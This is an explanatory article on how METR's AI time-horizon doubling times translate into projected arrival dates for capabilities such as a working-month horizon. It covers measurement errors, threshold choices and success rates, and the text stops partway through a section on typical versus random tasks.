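# Doubling Times and Arrival Dates in AI Capability Trends

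## What a doubling time tells you and what a date needs

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it to describe how fast the abilities of AI models grow. They measure the same ability in successive models, find that the measurements rise by a roughly constant factor each year, and report this growth as a doubling time in months.

People who hear a doubling time often want to know when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work. The doubling time alone is not enough to work that out, just as a car's speed is not enough to work out when it will arrive. You also need to know where the car is now and where it is going.

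The date matters in practice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to choosing their safeguards according to what their models can do, so a safeguard has to be ready by the time the capability arrives. Kwa and colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The best-known AI doubling time also comes from their paper, in which they found that the length of the software tasks the best models can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

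### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

Suppose an AI system can handle 10-minute tasks. If that length grows by a constant amount, such as 10 minutes every year, the growth is linear and reaches 110 minutes after ten years. If it grows by a constant factor, such as doubling every year, the growth is exponential and reaches 10,240 minutes, or about 170 hours. The doubling time fully determines the speed of exponential growth, because the growth factor over any period can be calculated from it. Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and doubling every 131 days means growing by a factor of about 6.9 a year.

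The base-2 logarithm, written log2, reverses the calculation: log2 of the ratio between two values gives the number of doublings between them. Going from 10 to 80 is an eightfold increase, and log2(8) = 3. The number of doublings need not be whole. For example, a tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Such an axis is necessary for AI trends because the values span a wide range. By Kwa and colleagues' measure, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could manage tasks of about two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, could manage tasks of about 110 minutes. On an ordinary axis tall enough for o3, GPT-2 and a model thirty times better would both appear to be near zero. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a steeper line means a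 shorter doubling time. The increase from two seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, which over a little more than six years comes to about 190 days each. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days by fitting a line to all 12 leading models of the period instead of using only the first and last.

Equal steps on this axis are equal multiples of human time, but need not be equally hard for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

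### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's trend tracks how quickly the time horizon of AI systems doubles. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. This measure is meant to give very different models a common unit. An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score, covers a fairly narrow range of difficulty. Early models fail most of it, and some years later the best models solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. A saturated benchmark no longer tells the best models apart, and its scores can't be compared with those on the harder benchmark that replaces it.

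METR's first task set, TH1, had 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that would take a human between one second and 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, where the programmer has to infer the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

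These lengths come mostly from timing people. METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and recorded over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The human baseline for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so if one needs an hour and the other four, the baseline is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. David Rein, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR chose this method because some people take much longer than others and it did not want them to dominate the figure. METR had no usable human time for 21 tasks and relied on a researcher's estimate.

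METR then connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and runs the loop in which it acts and sees the result. A model with its scaffold is called an agent, and each agent attempts each task about eight times. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a graded score, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

At this point METR has, for each model, a success rate on every task. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and mostly fail at long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to each model's results. With *t* for the human time a task takes and *p* for the model's chance of success, the curve is

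p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

For each model, METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When a task is exactly *h* long, the ratio *t* ÷ *h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the model succeeds at a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and at two thirds of tasks half as long. If *β* is 2, those shares are a fifth and four fifths.

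Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, doubted that human time is a good measure of difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation may do it about as quickly as others multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation is in some sense harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of its measure. Many tests already require rare knowledge, and models do very well on them but still struggle with errands. He thought working time comes closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted that this idea is hard to define precisely.

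To turn the horizons into a trend, METR plots each frontier model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a straight line. A frontier model is one that, on its release, scored at least as high as every earlier model. In January 2026 METR repeated this with a larger task set, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1. For models since 2023, METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days on the new set. Over the whole period since 2019, with TH1 readings used for the oldest models, the doubling time is still 196 days.

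### What a time horizon is not

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a five-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works by itself, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026), a January note on the limits of the method by one of the paper's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

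A long task in METR's sense is serial. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, some of which a model always completes and some of which it always fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would often be quicker.

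### The arrival formula

An arrival date is the date at which the measure reaches a threshold, the value that someone has decided to treat as the arrival of the capability. Call the threshold T, the starting level S and the doubling time D. If the doubling time does not change, then *d* days after the start date

level = S × 2^(d ÷ D)

The threshold falls on the day when the level equals T. Dividing both sides by S leaves 2^(d ÷ D) = T ÷ S. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives d ÷ D = log2(T ÷ S), which is the number of doublings still to go. Multiplying by D turns doublings into days:

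arrival date = start date + D × log2(T ÷ S)

Besides the start date, the formula takes a doubling time, a starting level and a threshold. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a 10% longer doubling time makes the wait 10% longer. The starting level and the threshold affect the wait only through the logarithm of their ratio, so halving the starting level or doubling the threshold adds exactly one doubling time to the wait.

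The doubling time can also be right when the horizons are wrong. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. For this reason Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any single model. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), supports this view. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

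The formula also assumes that D stays constant from the start date to the arrival date. Past data gives this decent support, since METR found that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve does. But the growth rate could still change, and it may already have, since the TH1.1 fit for models from 2024 onwards gives a doubling time of 89 days instead of 131.

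### A worked example: one working month

In this example, the threshold is a task of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Its 50% time horizon on TH1.1 is 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes.

A month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times 320 minutes. Since log2(31.3) = 4.97, the threshold is just under five doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, that takes 651 days, so the arrival date falls in early September 2027.

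Counting the doublings one by one gives the same result. On this trend, the horizon reaches 640 minutes in early April 2026, 1,280 in mid-August, 2,560 (about 43 hours) shortly before Christmas, and 5,120 in early May 2027. The next doubling, around 10 September 2027, brings it to 10,240 minutes, slightly past the one-month mark.

Older inputs give a later date. With o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and the original paper's 207-day doubling time, a one-month time horizon is 6.5 doublings away and arrives in late December 2028. Kwa and colleagues put it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The o3 date lies near the early end of that range partly because o3 scored above the long-run trend line, so a projection from o3 starts higher than one from the line.

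METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval (the range its statistical method reports as plausible) of 170 to 729 minutes. That estimate predates March 2026, when METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

Newer models score higher, but their scores are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. The problem seems to have persisted, since the full title of METR's November 2026 evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends "and are getting harder to measure".

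Cotra, who now works at METR, had used the same arithmetic in January 2026 to estimate the best model's time horizon at the end of the year rather than an arrival date. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and a little less than two doublings a year would put the best model somewhat below 20 hours. She raised her central guess to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, but by March she thought even that was much too low.

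Holding the doubling time fixed shows how much the starting level matters. The top row of the table below is the worked example. The middle row has the same doubling time but starts at 5 minutes, 64 times lower. That gap is realistic because METR reports that horizons on visual computer use, where a model has to work from what is on the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. The bottom row starts at 320 minutes again but doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run pace.

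| Trend | Level on 24 November 2025 | Doubling time | Doublings to 167 hours | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 320 minutes | 131 days | 4.97 | early September 2027 |
| Same speed, lower start | 5 minutes | 131 days | 10.97 | late October 2029 |
| Slower, same start | 320 minutes | 196 days | 4.97 | late July 2028 |

The worked example and the low-start trend have the same doubling time but reach the working month more than two years apart. On a logarithmic graph they are parallel lines, always six doublings, or 786 days, apart. The slow trend takes 50% longer to double than either of them, but it reaches the working month 15 months before the low-start trend.

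If both trends kept their pace, the faster one, which starts lower, would overtake the slower one in the spring of 2032, at a horizon of about 23,000 hours, or more than eleven years of one person's work. The slower trend would reach any shorter horizon first.

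## How an error in the starting level moves the date

In the table above, the low-start trend lay 64 times below the worked example and reached the working month 786 days later. A measurement error of that size would move the date by the same amount. Suppose METR reports a starting level S that is *c* times too high, so that the true level is S ÷ c. The true wait is then

D × log2(T ÷ (S ÷ c)) = D × log2(T ÷ S) + D × log2(c)

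The error adds a wait of D × log2(c), which does not depend on the threshold T. A twofold error therefore moves the date by one doubling time, later if the reported level is too high and earlier if it is too low, whether the threshold is a working day or a working year. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.32 doubling times, or 435 days if each doubling takes 131 days.

At the low end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval, 170 minutes, the working month is 5.88 doublings away and arrives in early January 2028. At the high end, 729 minutes, it is 3.78 doublings away and arrives in early April 2027. The worked example's date, early September 2027, lies between the two. If the threshold were a working year of 2,000 hours, the same two starting levels would give April 2029 and July 2028, which are also nine months apart.

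The faster the growth, the less an error in the starting level moves the date. A factor-of-two error moves it by 196 days at METR's long-run pace, 131 days at the pace since 2023 and 89 days at the pace since 2024. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa admits to having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference of 117 days at 131 days per doubling. Kwa also sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. At the same pace, those leads equal 18 and 34 days.

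### Too few long tasks

METR calculates a 95% interval by drawing task families (groups of similar tasks), tasks and attempts at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each draw. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. The interval is wide because TH1.1 has only about 80 families covering task lengths from one second to 30 hours, so a few tasks can determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%.

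Alexander Barry, who examined the modelling choices for METR in March 2026, considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. An error of that size moves the arrival date one doubling time earlier or later. The shortage of tasks was worse in TH1. *how to game the metr plot*, a critique on LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of most of the best models of 2025.

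Adding tasks to the benchmark makes the projected date less uncertain. On TH1, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, that interval gives a 15-month range for the date when the horizon reaches a working month. TH1.1 has twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, and its narrower interval reduces the range to nine months.

Changing the tasks also changes the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR switched to TH1.1, which moves a projected arrival date by 83 days. The software that runs the tests has some effect too. When METR moved the TH1 tasks from its own platform to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and reran them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR attributes most of the changes between TH1 and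 TH1.1 to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the new platform.

### Errors in the human times

The resampling treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. According to Fithian, a task in the whole set typically had about four human attempts, and for 29% of tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure.

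Barry estimated the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. In a separate forum comment, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates came within a factor of three of the measured times.

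Noise of this kind does not average out at the top of the range. The tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number whose times are too long by accident, in the same way that the top scorers on an exam include more than their share of lucky guessers. A model that solves those tasks gets credit for more hours than it earned. Barry tried two corrections:

- One was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.
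- The other, known as SIMEX, adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizons change as the noise grows, and extends that relationship backwards to the point of no noise. It lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

Barry does not put much weight on the exact SIMEX result. In the simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

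Other choices about human times lower the horizons instead. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although someone who gives up on a task after six hours would probably have needed more than six hours to finish it. Kwa says the failures are left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures in the November 2026 reanalysis, horizons rose by 28–47%. Using an ordinary average of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would also raise the human times, by about 25%.

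The starting level also depends on whose working time is used. METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long as a measure of expert work, because its contractors were new to each task. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. A horizon measured in their hours would be shorter and would take longer to reach a working month.

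### The fitted curve and the public tasks

METR's original fitting procedure penalized steep curves, a common statistical technique called regularization, and this made every curve a little too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% near the long end of the range, where there is little data, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. For weak models, the flattening tended to move the crossing to a shorter task. In March 2026, METR almost entirely removed the penalty. For a model whose horizon fell by the full 20%, the working month arrives 42 days later, which would move the worked example's date from early September to mid-October 2027.

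The logistic curve has a related weakness that the correction did not remove. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail tasks of a few minutes, but models sometimes do. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which again raises the 50% horizon. Barry tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record.

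Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Most gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models was best at predicting results on task families left out of the fit.

About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are publicly available, so models could have seen them in training. For most models, dropping these tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it lowers the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, five public AI research tasks that mainly involve making something run faster or score higher. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Barry suspects that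 the model is just good at this type of work, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

The table converts each of these choices into days at 131 days per doubling, counting only the change in the starting level.

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the regularization penalty | up to 20% lower for recent models | up to 42 days later | METR |
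| Use another curve | up to 35% lower for recent models | up to 81 days later | METR |
| Use private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | 97 days later | METR |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | 20–31 days later | METR |
| Correct for noisy human times | about 30% lower for the best models, possibly 0–60% | about 67 days later, possibly 0–173 | METR |
| Average human times arithmetically | about 25% higher | 42 days earlier | METR |
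| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 47–73 days earlier | ErnestScribbler |

Some of these effects overlap, so the rows can't be added together. Barry combined two of them for Opus 4.6 by applying the noise correction to only the private tasks, and got 5 hours 20 minutes. Starting from that figure instead of 12 hours delays the working month by 153 days.

### When the tasks run out

Opus 4.6's 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, is wider than Opus 4.5's mainly because of saturation. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails few tasks, the data give a lower bound on its horizon but barely limit how high it could be. The interval therefore runs from a little less than half the 12-hour estimate to more than five times it.

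Starting from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026 and doubling every 131 days, a 12-hour time horizon reaches a working month in mid-June 2027. A 5.3-hour horizon reaches it in November 2027, and a 66-hour horizon reaches it in late July 2026, which has already passed. The interval therefore covers 16 months of arrival dates. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results.

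A saturated task set needs longer tasks, and METR added some with TH2 in Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update. Some of these should take people far longer than anything in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

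If the new starting level is a 40-hour horizon in mid-November 2026, the working month is 2.06 doublings away and arrives in early July 2027. That is two months earlier than in the worked example and well inside the range calculated from Opus 4.5's interval. The date could easily be off by a few months, since "about a week" is a rough figure and the models came out somewhat before the report.

The new level also makes the top of Opus 4.6's interval look implausible. Counting back from 40 hours at 3.6 months per doubling puts the best models at around seven hours in February 2026, close to Barry's figure for the private tasks and far below 66 hours. The comparison is rough because using different tasks can shift every horizon up or down.

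### Why the doubling time is less affected

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis accounted for failures, small numbers of attempts, and tasks that nobody completed and for which METR had only an estimate, which widened the models' intervals by 14%. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date by 157 days, so this error alone could put the arrival of the working-month horizon anywhere from early April 2027 to February 2028.

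An error that scales every model's horizon by the same factor changes the arrival date but not the doubling time. Suppose METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, and two models released 262 days apart have reported horizons of 60 and 240 minutes. Their true horizons are then 30 and 120 minutes. Either way, the two models are two doublings apart, so the doubling time is 131 days. But the better model is one doubling further from any threshold than its reported horizon suggests, so at this pace the trend reaches the threshold 131 days later.

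Even a large error in the starting level can have little effect on the date. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis by Moss, concluded that METR's horizons for an 80% success rate were too long by about a factor of ten. Correcting them moved the projected dates by no more than about a year, because the correction lowers the trend line without changing its slope much.

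An error that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time. Newer models have longer horizons, so a mistake confined to long tasks raises or lowers only the recent end of the trend line. Kwa expects this to matter little over the full trend, since the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. An error that grew from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest would change the number of doublings by one in about 13, and the doubling time by about 8%.

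The same error changes the doubling time more in a trend fitted to recent models, because the trend spans fewer doublings. On TH1.1, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 for Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. If METR had overstated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two and got the short ones right, the real growth would be 5.5 doublings and the doubling time about 18% longer, 155 days instead of 131. With the starting level also halved, the trend would reach a working month about nine months later than in the worked example. Overstating all the tasks by a factor of two would delay it by only 131 days.

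Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has raised this possibility. Most of the long tasks have no human times, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler points to another version, which can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better people, the times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. Recent horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

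Something similar happened between TH1 and TH1.1, though METR changed the tasks as well as their lengths. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

### Starting levels in other domains

The largest differences in level are between domains and don't come from measurement error. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains, but at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while horizons in visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, visual computer use would reach any given horizon 1.9 to 2.4 years after software. At the long-run pace of 196 days, the delay would be 2.9 to 3.6 years.

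Physical work can lag by as much. Kwa gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, against 122 minutes for software on TH1. That is a factor of 61, or a little over two years at 131 days per doubling. This assumes that horizons for physical work grow as fast as those for software, which is a guess.

Starting levels also differ within software. Cotra thought in March 2026 that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications, such as writing a C compiler or moving a large game to a new platform. That is at least three doublings, or 13 months, ahead of Opus 4.6's 12 hours on METR's less precisely specified tasks.

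Some collections of tasks may have no starting level to use. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, a job's price had no relation to how often models succeeded at it. Price should be a decent stand-in for the hours a job takes, and Kwa does not know why the usual decline in success on longer tasks does not appear there. If success does not fall as jobs get longer, the curve of success against job length has no 50% point, and the arrival formula can't be applied.

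## Where the threshold is set: task length and success rate

The wait in the arrival formula depends on the ratio of the threshold to the starting level. METR measures the starting level, but forecasters choose the threshold by deciding how long a task an AI system must complete, and how reliably, before they say the capability has arrived.

### How long the task must be

The table extends the worked example, which starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and doubles every 131 days, to other lengths.

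| Threshold at 50% success | Doublings from 320 minutes | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (working day) | 0.58 | early February 2026 |
| 40 hours (working week) | 2.91 | around 10 December 2026 |
| 167 hours (working month) | 4.97 | early September 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (working year) | 8.55 | mid-December 2028 |
| 250,000 hours (125 working years) | 15.52 | mid-June 2031 |

Moving the threshold from a working month to a working year adds 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months, and 23 months at METR's long-run pace of 196 days per doubling. Large disagreements about task length therefore lead to smaller disagreements about dates. A working year is 250 times as long as a working day, but at the faster pace the trend gets from one to the other in under three years.

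An eight-hour time horizon has already been used to test how fast AI is progressing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) explained that there had been good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because AI companies were scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and starting much larger training runs. Reaching eight hours by August 2025 would have been a sign of such progress. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, when the trend in the table reaches it.

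In January 2026, Cotra's 80th percentile for the best horizon at the end of the year was around 40 hours, so she gave a working week about a one-in-five chance. By mid-November, the best models could reportedly finish week-long tasks, slightly ahead of the table's date, though METR had changed its task set by then.

Kwa uses the working month of 167 hours. In his January note for METR, he counts the date of a 167-hour horizon, which he gives as 2030, among the most important results of the original paper, along with the slope of the trend. A month of 24-hour days has 720 hours, which is 2.1 doublings more, so a horizon of that length arrives nine months later at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Moss's reanalysis probably uses the longer month, because it has the same doubling time as the worked example but reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2028, a year later than in that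 example.

The longest threshold in the table comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Moss, the group associates 125 years with what it calls an Automated Coder, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming. No programmer spends 125 years on one task, so the figure makes more sense as an allowance for the difference between benchmark tasks and a job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, so an AI may need a horizon far longer than any task in a job before it can do the whole job. Anyone who expects a large mismatch between the benchmark and real work has a reason to set the threshold high. At the table's doubling time, raising the threshold from one working year to 125 adds seven doublings, or two and a half years.

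All but the first of these thresholds lie beyond the longest tasks in TH1.1, which take people about 30 hours. A working month is 2.5 doublings past that point and 125 working years is 13. Fithian sees no reason why longer tasks should keep getting harder for AI at the rate seen so far. Kwa doubts that the measure has a clear meaning at such lengths, since most months-long work involves other people and none of METR's tasks do. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do that person's whole job unsupervised. METR has no tasks for distinguishing these two abilities.

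### How often the AI must succeed

A 50% success rate is a low bar for work that is expensive to get wrong. Kwa thinks some tasks, where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. The horizon at a higher success rate is shorter, and METR's fitted curve determines how much shorter. Solving the curve for the task length at which a model succeeds with probability *p*, with *h* again as the 50% horizon and *β* as the steepness, gives the formula in Barry's March note for METR:

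horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is a quarter. The 80% horizon therefore falls short of the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/β). In general the factor is (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β), and taking its base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two horizons:

extra doublings = log2(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ β

If later models have curves of the same steepness, the trend at the higher success rate runs parallel to the 50% trend. The delay between reaching a task length at 50% and reaching it at the higher rate is then the same for every task length, and equals the number of doublings between the two trends times the doubling time.

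The next table uses *β* = 0.6, which is about right for Opus 4.6. That model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, roughly ten times its 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The third column shows the horizons on this curve for a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes.

| Success rate | Extra doublings | Horizon, if 320 minutes at 50% | Working month arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 320 minutes | early September 2027 |
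| 80% | 3.3 | 32 minutes | mid-November 2028 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8 minutes | late July 2029 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 29 seconds | mid-January 2031 |
| 99% | 11.0 | 9 seconds | late August 2031 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the arrival date by about as much as lengthening the task from a working month to a working year. Raising it to 99% delays arrival by four years.

These delays depend heavily on *β*. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released shortly before Opus 4.5, *β* was about 0.83, so the delay would be 2.4 doublings for the 80% threshold and about 8 for the 99% threshold. The 99% delay would be 13 months shorter than in the table. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 42 minutes, longer than the table's 32, because the model's *β* on TH1.1 is closer to 0.68.

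The choice of success rate can also change whether a new model looks like progress. A reader's comment on the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* listed the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons of various models, including 5.2 for GPT-5 and 10.6 for Opus 4.5. The two models' 50% horizons on TH1 were 137 and 289 minutes, so their 80% horizons were about 26 and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled in the three and a half months between these releases, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

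The post's author and the reader disagree about whether this is part of a pattern. The author finds that the curves of OpenAI's models have become flatter over time, though the trend is noisy. The reader points out that the ratio rose from 3.5 for GPT-3.5 to 6.8 for o1, then fell to 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the curves keep getting flatter, 80% horizons will double more slowly than 50% horizons and fall further behind them.

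Part of the flatness comes from the method. METR fits only two numbers per model, so Kwa does not regard the 80% horizon as an independent measurement. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens its whole curve. Most of Barry's corrections, which lower the 50% horizons of recent models, raise their 80% horizons:

- Other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, which would bring an 80% threshold forward by up to 131 days.
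- Noise in the human times pulls 80% horizons down, because a long task wrongly labelled as short does more damage than the reverse. Correcting for it might raise them by about 20%, or 34 days.
- Counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, which lowered its 50% horizon to 9 hours, nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The gap between the two shrank from 3.4 doublings to about 2.2, which cuts the delay from 14 months to about 9.

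Using only the private tasks works in the other direction for most recent models and lowers their 80% horizons.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

The nine seconds in the table comes from a formula, and METR has no data that could confirm it. To measure a 99% horizon, researchers would have to find the task length at which a model fails one time in a hundred. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, while TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths.

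Failures are rare at high success thresholds, so measuring them takes many tasks. A model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 74% chance of passing 30 in a row, and a model that fails 3% still has a 40% chance, so 30 tasks aren't enough to distinguish them reliably. Over 300 tasks, the first model would fail about three on average and the second about nine. The tasks also have to be varied, because the failures that matter in use may come from an unusual type of task that a narrow set would leave out.

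Measuring a 99% horizon would require tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or unfairly graded, even a perfect model scores 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Barry mentions research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. At the upper end of that range, even people would barely have a 99% horizon.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

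Researchers disagree even about what an 80% horizon means. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings. The first is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of typical difficulty for that length. The second, which Moss calls marginal, is the length at which the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task picked at random from all tasks of that length.

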